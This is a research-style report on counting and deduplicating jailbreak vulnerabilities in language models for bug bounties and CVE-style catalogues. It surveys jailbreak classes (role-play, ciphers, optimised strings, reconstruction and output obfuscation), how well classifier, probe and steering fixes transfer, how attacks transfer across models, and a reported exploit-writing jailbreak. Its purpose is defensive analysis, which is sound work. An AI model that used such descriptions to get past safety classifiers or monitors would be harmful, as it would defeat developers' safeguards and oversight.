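| Monitor on activations | The model's internal activity | Uneven: good against some new attacks, poor against others |

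The amount and quality of training data also matter. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 256 examples of recovering from a harmful opening, which made several attacks less effective and hardly affected ordinary answers. The safety training that ruined OpenChat-3.5 used fewer examples and a cruder method.

### Learning from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. Their test system was a language model behind an input classifier. They attacked it with six strategies, including ciphers, requests hidden inside other tasks, and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. They also prepared a variant of each strategy and kept it out of the training data. The cipher variant, for instance, used Morse code instead of the two codes in the original attack.

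The researchers built five kinds of fix, some from as few as one successful example per strategy. To get more training data, they had another language model imitate each example but ask for different kinds of harmful help. They requested 1,000 imitations per strategy.

The best fix was a retrained classifier. With one real example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over three guarded models. Counting originals and variants together, 12% of attacks still succeeded without the imitations, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations.

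A text filter built from patterns written by a language model cut successes on the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than the retrained classifier did. A developer using the filter would therefore be more likely to count a variant as a new flaw.

To keep the retrained classifier from refusing everything, Peng and colleagues also set its threshold so that the system refused as many harmless requests as before. However, they took the harmless requests for both training and testing from the same collection, WildChat, which probably wasn't in the original classifier's training data. The low number of false refusals may partly result from retraining on that collection.

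The researchers trained each fix on all six strategies at once, so the 93.6% doesn't belong in the fix-transfer table. For example, the variant of the gradual conversation also encoded the user's messages. The classifier may have stopped it by recognising the gradual approach, or may have learned to recognise encoded text from the cipher attack. Separating these explanations would require building six fixes, one from each strategy, and testing each against all six. The experiment also didn't test any strategy that was wholly absent from training.

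### Attacks missing from the training data

A regularly retrained classifier has far more to learn from. Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.8% to 99.7%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. Using human labels for every new prompt would have worked no better than using the classifier's own labels.

This depended on starting with enough human-labelled data. When the researchers began with one week of it instead of a month, the version that used its own labels couldn't get false alarms down to 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a version retrained on human labels.

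The retrained classifier still caught only 14% of successful GCG prompts and 10% of successful AutoDAN prompts, both from unfamiliar automated attacks. A fix built from one of the handwritten jailbreaks would probably have done no better, so on this evidence R4 and R1 are separate flaws.

Piet and colleagues also tried to recognise jailbreaks by their effect. When an answer looked harmful, they replaced the user's request in the prompt with ten other harmful requests, one at a time. If the new answers covered at least five types of harm, they classed the prompt as a jailbreak. This method caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. Its false alarm rate on the main dataset was about 1%.

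The method searches for prompts that work for many kinds of harmful request. Every universal jailbreak does this, whichever weakness it exploits, so the attacks' breadth is not evidence that they share a flaw.

Another way to test a classifier on unfamiliar attacks is to train it on all but one category of jailbreak and then try it on the missing one. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports nearly perfect detection for three categories in the same group, privilege escalation. When the researchers left out one of these, similar jailbreaks remained in the training data. The more distinctive a strategy was, the less likely the classifier was to detect it.

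A bounty judge could use a test like this on a new report. If a classifier trained on every earlier report stops the new attack, the attack probably resembles a known one, though the judge can't tell from this test which earlier report it duplicates.

General defences can also work better against some attacks than others. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence tested under 23 attack conditions and scored on a scale where 10 is worst. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for one cipher attack, but only from 10 to 8 for strings optimised by random search. An attacker can re-optimise such a string to get round small changes that a defence makes to the prompt.

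### Repairs inside the model

Obidov and colleagues came closest to measuring rows of the fix-transfer table. Their defence scales the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads up or down, depending on the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They built separate versions from plain harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG strings, using 15 harmful prompts of one kind and 15 harmless prompts for each version. They then tested each version on all nine kinds of harmful prompt.

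The version built from plain harmful requests gave these results:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused before | Harmful prompts refused after | Former successes stopped (estimate) | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5% | 98.7% | 90% | 99.4%, 99.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.7% | 93.5% | 83% | 99.0%, 98.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 7B | 43.2% | 93.1% | 88% | 99.4%, 99.2% |
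| Vicuna 13B | 77.8% | 98.8% | 94% | 97.8%, 96.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.8% | 98.1% | 87% | 99.8%, 99.6% |

The estimates assume that the fix didn't cause any new prompts to work. On OpenChat, for instance, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 56.8% to 6.9%, so the fix stopped about 88% of the prompts that had worked before.

The fix was derived from requests that contained no jailbreak, so it can't be specific to any one jailbreak. It seems to have strengthened refusal in general, with little effect on ordinary requests. Read literally, the one-fix rule would still count most of these attacks as exploiting a single flaw. The average also covers less variety than nine kinds of prompt might suggest, since six are optimised strings.

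This result suggests another control for the table. A tester could build a fix from plain harmful requests and call its row F(0,j). Suppose a fix built from role-play stops 85% of the optimised strings that used to succeed. If the fix built from plain requests also stops 85%, we can't infer from the transfer whether role-play and the strings are connected.

Piet and colleagues' classifier was trained on thousands of handwritten jailbreaks and caught 14% of successful GCG prompts. The repair inside the model, trained on 15 plain requests, stopped roughly 70% to 91% of the GCG prompts that had previously worked, depending on the model. The experiments used different models and data, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the comparison complicates the one-fix rule, because a developer who relied on the classifier would count GCG as a separate flaw, while one who repaired the model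 might not.

Attackers can also adapt to a fix. Obidov and colleagues reran GCG directly against the repaired models, along with PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. On average, the repaired models had refused about 95% of the old GCG and PAIR prompts but refused only 85% of the new ones, so nearly three times as many attacks got through. F(i,j) therefore depends on whether "attack j" means a collection of old prompts or a method that someone can rerun.

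Fixes can transfer well between topics. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tests a repair on LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that reads images and text. Like the subtraction of jailbreak vectors, the repair removes a direction from the activations. The researchers calculated a direction from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals in one category of harm, then used it against jailbreaks in four other categories. The jailbreaks' average success rates were within 1.8 percentage points of those for the main version of the repair. This is good evidence that the repair isn't tied to one subject, but the test didn't vary the jailbreak technique.

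### Redesigning a classifier system

A fix can also be broad because the developer doesn't build it from any particular attack. Anthropic trained its original Constitutional Classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, on artificial examples generated from written categories of harmful and permitted content. Such a system has no row in the fix-transfer table, since there is no attack i, but it can stop many kinds of jailbreak.

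In further testing, two classes of attack got past this pair. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless text and has the model put it back together. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt. In January 2026 Anthropic described an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together and was meant to catch both kinds of attack.

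The two classes of attack use different techniques, but a single redesign might stop both. If it did, a CVE analyst could count them as one flaw, the lack of a classifier that checked the whole exchange. To support this count, someone would need to measure how often each class succeeded before and after the redesign.

Anthropic instead reported how often human testers broke each version of the system. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

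| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation monitor, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newer systems appear stronger, and not because they refuse more requests, but testers found few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old pair, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The comparison is also less certain because the systems guarded different models.

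Two versions of one attack could both meet the definition, so the 13 vulnerabilities in the old system might come from fewer than 13 weaknesses. Testers could also choose their own methods, so a fall in the overall rate doesn't show which classes of attack the redesign stopped.

The activation monitor in the last system is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations. Anthropic tested an earlier version on about 7,000 exchanges by testers whose work was never used in training. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, nearly as low as with a classifier that uses much more compute. However, the new testers may have used techniques already in the training data, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than a test on a technique left out of training would be.

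The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. Two jailbreaks that both get past one safeguard, and so look like one flaw, may therefore not both get past another. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though Anthropic had set them to refuse the same share of WildChat requests. A refusal limit based only on general conversation would not have revealed this difference.

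### The Fable 5 repair

At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Amazon researchers then reported a technique that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

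The government's export control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. It called this a narrow jailbreak and argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

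Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

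The new classifier succeeded against the reported technique over 99% of the time. This result measures a fix against the attack that prompted it, so it is one diagonal entry, F(i,i), in the fix-transfer table. It is good evidence that the fix worked on that attack. Anthropic gave no figure for related techniques, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would stop a disguised version of the request or a different way of getting the same help.

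Anthropic described the classifier as targeting the behaviour in the report, so it may block other prompts that lead to the same behaviour, however they are worded. But if it recognises only that behaviour, the same technique might still work for a different cybersecurity task.

The rise in false alarms makes the 99% harder to interpret. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, and the earlier figure of under 5% doesn't help much because it includes correct triggers as well as false alarms. The classifier may now detect the reported technique specifically, or it may have become stricter about all requests to examine code. If it only became stricter, it would also stop some unrelated jailbreaks that involve code, and the one-fix rule would wrongly count them as the same vulnerability as the Amazon technique.

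Anthropic plans to refine the classifier to reduce these false alarms, and the changes could also affect which other attacks it stops. The company has already revised Fable 5's separate biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that researchers who study treatments sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause a disease, so legitimate and harmful requests can look alike. A revision that allows more of these researchers' requests may also allow a jailbreak that the earlier version happened to stop.

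Anthropic could test whether greater strictness explains the cybersecurity fix by making the old classifier strict enough to flag as many harmless coding requests as the new one, then trying the Amazon technique on both. If the old classifier also blocked about 99% of attempts, strictness alone would explain the result. If it blocked far fewer, the new classifier must have learned something more specific. Trying other reported jailbreaks on both classifiers would then show how far that learning transfers.

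## One attack, several models

A jailbreak found on one model often works on others, including models from different companies, each of which can fix only its own. The models may share a flaw, or the attack may be strong enough to get past several unrelated defences. The evidence for a shared flaw is good when the models were built from the same trained weights, but much weaker when we know only that the same prompt works on them all.

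### How reliably attacks transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the best-known claim of attack transfer, reported that optimised strings like R4 worked on both open and commercial models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the same method on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Strings optimised on Llama-2 7B failed on Llama-2 13B, and vice versa.

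These failures don't show that the two Llama models have different flaws. Even strings optimised on Llama-2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. We can't learn much about what a model shares with others from an attack that barely works on its original target.

Newer attacks also transfer unevenly. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, the attack that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. It exploits most language models' tendency to continue from an agreeable opening.

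### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) asked whether jailbreaks transfer more often between models that represent text in similar ways. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open models, which had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Another model judged the answers.

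To measure similarity, they ran harmless prompts through two models and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. For every prompt p, they found the k other prompts whose activations were closest to it in model A, written N_A(p), and did the same in model B. The similarity of the models is the average over all prompts of

|N_A(p) ∩ N_B(p)| / k

If k is 100 and 42 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that prompt contributes 0.42. The measure works even when the models have different numbers of layers or activations per token, because it compares only which prompts are close together in each model.

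Both the similarity between two models and a jailbreak's strength on the first helped predict transfer to the second. However, in a talk about the study, Angell (2026) described the correlation between similarity and transfer as loose across all pairs of models. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer, but some less similar pairs had high transfer.

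Persona jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than cipher jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues suggest that personas exploit something models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. But, as with the MLCommons benchmark, a cipher that works on one model may fail on another only because the second model can't read it, so both could still have the same flaw.

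### Making two models more alike

A correlation could arise because similar models often come from the same company and had similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity themselves. They used distillation, training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to only harmless requests. To keep the student from losing its safeguards, they added 5,120 refusals that the student had written.

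They did this with three pairs of models, each with a student and a teacher from different families. Similarity rose in all three, most when Qwen 2.5 14B learned from a larger Gemma 2 model (from 0.28 to 0.42). Jailbreaks that worked on the student then became more likely to work on the teacher, slightly for the smallest pair and more for the others. Strings optimised against the student also transferred to the teacher more often, and for the larger pairs the share that worked rose by around half or more.

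This is better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't show that the student acquired the teacher's flaws. The teacher never changed, and the researchers counted only jailbreaks that worked on the student. Suppose ten jailbreaks work on the student and four of them also work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 40%. If the student learns to refuse two of the six that the teacher already refuses, the rate rises to 50%, even though the models share no more weaknesses than before.

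One jailbreak, which asked the model to role-play as an amoral chatbot, worked on Qwen 2.5 7B almost 90% of the time. The jailbreak became much less effective after Qwen was distilled from Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted it. Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the improvement came from Llama or was a side effect of fine-tuning.

The new optimised strings are harder to explain this way, because the researchers created them after distillation. But if distillation made the student harder to break, the strings that still broke it may have been stronger, and stronger attacks transfer better. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated third model as the teacher would help, because transfer to the original teacher should rise less if similarity is the reason.

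An audience member at the talk also objected that a model would represent harmless text in almost the same way just before and just after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only after it. High similarity on harmless prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that two models have the same safeguards or the same gaps in them.

### Predicting susceptibility from behaviour

The similarity measure requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared the text of models' answers instead. They collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers, turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and placed models close together if their answers to the same prompts were similar.

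One method predicted how often jailbreaks would succeed on a new model from its position among the other models and its results on a few test prompts. With ten prompts instead of the full 2,622, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. Placing models by their answers to harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as placing them by their answers to a typical category of harmful ones.

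These predictions help someone decide which models to test first. They don't show which flaws a model has, because the method predicts only an overall success rate. Two models could each be vulnerable to 30% of jailbreaks, with none in common.

Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences transfer. Each defence put one example of an attack followed by a refusal before the user's prompt. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models and tried it on others. Defences from the model that behaved most like the target lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for defences from another model by the target's provider. With a different judge of attack success, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points.

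A model's behaviour was thus a slightly better guide than the company that made it. But the defences also made models refuse harmless requests. The models for which the researchers had chosen the defences went from answering 73% of harmless requests to 41%. When a fix makes models refuse that many harmless requests, its success on other models is poor evidence that they share a flaw.

### Shared training data

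One explanation for transfer is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with unusually good controls in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection had different random starting weights and saw the text in a different order. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

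Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely their success rates on individual prompts correlated, after correcting for the randomness of the answers. They also took the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, and checked how many of them the other model failed to refuse that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
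|---|---|---|
| Initial training run, text and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Text and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Whether two models were trained on the same text made little difference. Whether they came from the same training run mattered much more, even though two runs on the same text would seem to produce the same model for most purposes. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on another model from the same run 67% of the time, compared with 27% for a model from a different run.

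Even repeating a training run with the same starting weights and order of text but on different hardware gave a correlation of only about 0.84. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore seems to depend partly on accidents of training that no developer controls or records.

The text still accounted for about half of the variation in how often models broke overall. None of the comparisons in the table varied the safety training, so shared safety data could explain much of the 0.779. For instance, two companies that used the same public collection of refusals might both lack examples in cipher. That gap would be a common cause, and correcting the collection would help both companies if they retrained.

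The largest of these models had one billion parameters, so the results may not apply to commercial systems. The automated judge also missed many refusals. With human labels on four of the models, sharing a training run still made a difference, though it appeared somewhat smaller.

### Copied answers

Developers also train models on other models' answers. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's undesirable traits from harmless training data. If a student acquired a weakness this way, there would be a good case for treating it as the same vulnerability as the teacher's, much as a bug remains the same bug when a programmer copies the code.

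However, a student model can evidently learn to imitate its teacher's refusals without becoming equally hard to jailbreak. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama-2 7B on ordinary conversations with answers from the safety-trained version, and it learned to refuse almost all plain harmful requests. But models trained only on example answers, as this one was, were generally much easier to break with optimised strings than models also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Knowing that one model learned from another therefore doesn't establish whether it got a particular flaw from the other model's answers.

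### Similar behaviour from different internals

Models might also come to represent text in similar ways without any copying, because they all learn from human language. Angell and colleagues favour this explanation. If it is right, attacks would often transfer even between models from unrelated companies, but the similarity can be hard to see inside the models.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that two models can break on exactly the same inputs while using different internal features. Suppose a model turns an input x into activations φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second model has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that can be inverted. Its output is

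(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

which is the same for every input. Any prompt that breaks the first model must break the second.

An attack on one model's activations may not work on another. Suppose the first model has activations (3, 1) and weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. If the second model stores the same two numbers in reverse order, its activations are (1, 3), its weights are (0, 1), and its output is also 3. Subtracting 3 from the first activation changes the first model's output to 0 but leaves the second model's at 3.

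Gupta and colleagues optimised attacks that feed numbers directly into a model in place of text, and these mostly failed on other models. Text strings optimised on two models that read both images and text could succeed up to 100% of the time on some other models but never worked on others.

This is consistent with Angell and colleagues. Reversing the order of the activations leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so their measure would give the two models in the example a similarity of 1. But anyone who counts flaws by internal features would first have to work out which features in one model correspond to which in the other. Otherwise, they might count two flaws in models that behave identically.

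### Attacks strong enough for unrelated defences

An attack can also transfer because it is strong. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks with high success rates on one model were more likely to work on another. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) links the transfer of optimised strings to how far they push a model's activations away from its refusal direction. Neither result requires the two models to have the same weakness, since a strong enough attack can overcome different defences.

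Attacks that combine techniques can transfer for a similar reason. R3, the role-play request in a cipher, might work on model A because role-play gets past A's safety training, and on model B because B's safety training contained no ciphers. The same prompt would then exploit a different flaw in each model. A tester could check by trying each technique alone on both models. If role-play alone works on A but not on B, and the cipher alone works on B, there are two flaws.

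A prompt that works on several models may reveal a common flaw if it works because of shared weights, copied answers or the same gap in safety data. If the models developed similar representations independently, they have the same kind of weakness, but each developer still has to repair its own model. If the attack is simply strong, the models may have nothing relevant in common.

### Two jailbreaks that break the same models

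Comparing jailbreaks by the models they break can be misleading when some models have weak safeguards. Suppose a tester runs two jailbreaks on ten models, and each succeeds on the same three. If those three have weak safeguards, almost any two jailbreaks would give this result. If instead every set of three models were equally likely, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 120, and it would look like strong evidence that the jailbreaks exploit the same flaw.

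The tester can partly correct for this by comparing success rates:

| Jailbreak | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 80% | 20% |
| Cipher 1 | 70% | 10% |
| Cipher 2 | 10% | 70% |

In these invented figures, role-play and cipher 1 both do 60 points better on A than on B, which could just mean that A has weaker safeguards. Cipher 2 does better on B, so it probably depends on something different from the other two. The reason might still be a difference in ability, for example if A can't read cipher 2.

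Chang and colleagues applied this kind of correction to 1,212 prompts built from 91 templates and 300 requests. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. Models that shared a training run had been more correlated than unrelated models by 0.210, and after the correction that gap rose to 0.525. Much of the agreement between unrelated models had evidently come from strong templates and requests that were hard to refuse, so it was weak evidence that the models shared specific flaws.

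After such a correction, two jailbreaks that still succeed and fail on the same models would be good candidates for exploiting the same flaw. The tester would need many models with different training, because ten versions of one base model provide little more evidence than one.

### One identifier or several

Under the CVE rules, a flaw in a software library shared by two products can have one identifier. A flaw in two chatbots built on the same base model could be treated the same way. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two such models had almost the same vulnerabilities, though they also had the same safety training. Models that different companies trained separately are more like independent implementations. If the same jailbreak works on two of these, it may be best to record one kind of weakness, as a CWE entry does, and a separate vulnerability for each model.

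Two products can share some parts but not others. A flaw in the refusal training that Claude Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5 could have one identifier for both models. A flaw in a classifier that guards only Fable 5 would be a flaw in Fable 5 alone, even if the same prompt got a harmful answer from Mythos 5.

Outsiders often don't know whether two commercial models share a base. CVE assigns separate identifiers by default in that case, which would split a single flaw into several if the models do share one. The models' behaviour might help show whether they do. Chang and colleagues could identify which of 75 training runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using the success rates of only 50 random jailbreak prompts against it. They showed this only for models with the same kind of safety training, and a match would not prove that a given jailbreak exploits the part the models share.

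### Reporting to every affected company

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company needs to know about it, whether it exploits one flaw or several. The confidentiality terms of bounty programmes can stop researchers from telling every affected company. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and Anthropic's forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without express consent. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say it is legally unclear whether a researcher who has signed such an agreement may report the same jailbreak to a second company.

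Anthropic has a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement and can also report it to other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Some companies have no suitable channel. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

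In August 2026 Gleave and Barton-Cooper proposed that confidentiality terms allow reports to governments and to other affected companies. They also proposed a clearing house that would accept reports year-round and grade them by a common standard. It would notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the companies a limited period to fix the vulnerability before the researcher could publish. The companies would jointly fund the bounties.

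The precedent for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The project is at an early stage, and companies don't have to take part.

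Joint funding would let a clearing house pay once for an attack that breaks five companies' models, without deciding whether the attack exposed one flaw or five. The clearing house would still need a separate entry for each model to track repairs, since one company might fix its model in a week while another took months. Its staff would also have to run each attack on many models to know which companies to notify, and the results would help show which attacks consistently succeed and fail together.

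## Where the criteria disagree and what could decide between them

A bounty judge, a developer and an outside evaluator could each apply their own criteria correctly to the four reports and still count different numbers of vulnerabilities. The table compares R1, the role-play, with each of the other three. "Definition" marks a verdict that follows from the meaning of the criterion, so no experiment could change it. "Test" marks a verdict that depends on how the system behaves, so the entry is only the most likely answer given the evidence so far.

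| Criterion | R2 (role-play, reworded) | R3 (role-play in a cipher) | R4 (optimised nonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Different (definition) | Different (definition) | Different (definition) |
| Same technique | Same (definition) | One technique in common (definition), but which one matters is uncertain (test) | Different (definition) |
| Same fix | Probably the same (test) | Perhaps the same in one direction only (test) | Depends on the kind of fix (test) |
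| Same cause | Probably the same (test) | Probably one cause in common (test) | Probably different (test) |
| Same internal features | Probably the same (test) | Perhaps different (test) | Perhaps the same (test) |
| No separate flaws | No verdict (definition) | No verdict (definition) | No verdict (definition) |

Among the criteria that give a verdict on R2, only exact wording clearly makes it a new flaw, so a judge can call it a duplicate with some confidence. The criteria disagree most about R4. Role-play and optimised nonsense are different techniques, but both may suppress the same refusal signal inside the model. A classifier trained on handwritten jailbreaks missed most optimised strings, while some repairs inside a model stopped both kinds of attack.

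Verdicts that follow from a definition are easy to reach, but they provide no information about the safeguards. A judge who knows that R1 and R4 use different techniques still doesn't know whether the developer needs one repair or two.

### Fixes that work in one direction

The same-fix criterion comes closest to what a developer needs to know, but it may not sort jailbreaks into separate groups. Suppose report K describes a jailbreak that works in any of ten ciphers, and report M describes the same jailbreak in Morse code, one of the ten. A fix for K that decodes all ten ciphers also stops M, but a fix for M that decodes only Morse code leaves the other nine working. If each cipher accounts for a tenth of K's successes, the fix-transfer table has F(K,M) = 1 and F(M,K) = 0.1.

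A judge who requires each fix to work against the other attack counts two flaws here, and a judge who requires this of only one fix counts one. A catalogue could avoid the choice by listing M as a special case of K, much as CWE has both general and specific entries. That would suit a developer planning repairs, but a bounty programme would still have to decide whether a special case earns a reward.

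### Matches that don't chain

Even when fixes work in both directions, attack A may match B and B may match C without A matching C. In this table of invented numbers, two attacks match if the fix for each stops at least 80% of the other's previously successful attempts.

| Fix built from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

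Jailbreak A can match B, and B can match C, even though A and C don't match. This could happen if B needs two weaknesses, and A exploits one while C exploits the other. Closing either weakness stops B, and a classifier trained on B might learn to recognise both.

Merging along chains puts all three attacks in one group, so they count as one flaw. Requiring every pair in a group to match gives two flaws, but B could be grouped with either A or C. The table gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

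Software projects routinely merge duplicate reports along chains. In the issue tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a duplicate report links to the report it duplicates, which may itself be a duplicate. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, followed these links back to the original reports, which reduced 25,358 security reports to 21,453 originals. Merging this way works well if every link joins two reports of the same faulty code. If links recorded only that two jailbreaks were similar enough, a long chain could join attacks with nothing in common.

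Ball and colleagues' steering experiment contains a real example of matches that don't chain. Here are the shares of jailbreaks stopped for three types on MPT 7B, with 20 jailbreaks behind each entry:

| Vector subtracted | Ban on refusal phrases | Role-play as an evil confidant | Request for an encyclopaedia article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on refusal phrases | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Role-play as an evil confidant | 100% | 100% | 55% |
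| Request for an encyclopaedia article | 100% | 85% | 100% |

With a cut-off of 80%, the ban on refusal phrases matches both of the others, but those two match each other in only one direction. The 85% is 17 jailbreaks out of 20, so the true figure could easily be below the cut-off. The 55% is more clearly below it, but it is also one of the lowest of 196 entries, so chance may have made it lower than the true figure.

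The full results for MPT cover 14 types of jailbreak, or 91 pairs. At the same cut-off, 78 pairs match in both directions and the other 13 in only one. Merging types along chains of matches gives one flaw, while requiring every pair within a flaw to match in both directions gives at least three. On Qwen1.5 14B, all 12 types match each other, so both rules give one flaw.

The one-way failures may come from weak fixes. If the encyclopaedia vector is a poor fix and the role-play vector a good one, the results will differ by direction even if both attacks exploit the same flaw. On Qwen, the perfect matches may reflect only a general push towards refusal, since even the vector from the weak Italian translations stopped most jailbreaks. The researchers set no limit on false refusals. A fairer test would adjust the strength of each fix until all caused the same number of false refusals.

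### How many flaws remain undiscovered

The choice of criterion can completely change an estimate of how many flaws nobody has found yet. Suppose two teams test the same model. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team therefore found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found about a quarter of all the flaws there are, its 15 must be a quarter of the total:

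N = n₁ × n₂ / m = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number both found. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which biologists use to count animals by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a second catch carry tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions software faults as another use. Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

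Suppose another judge looks at the same prompts and merges them more loosely. The first team's finds now count as 8 flaws and the second team's as 6, still with 5 in common. The estimate falls to (8 × 6) / 5 = 9.6, or about 10. Together the teams have found 9, so there may be only one left. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives 55 for the stricter judge and 9.5 for the looser one, so the correction hardly narrows the gap.

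A developer might act differently on the two estimates. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that finding and removing the remaining vulnerabilities is reasonable if there are few of them, and recommends faster patching and systems that can withstand flaws if there are many. By this reasoning, a developer who accepted the strict judge's figures would build broader safeguards, while one who accepted the loose judge's figures would search for the last one or two flaws.

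### Why overlap estimates go wrong

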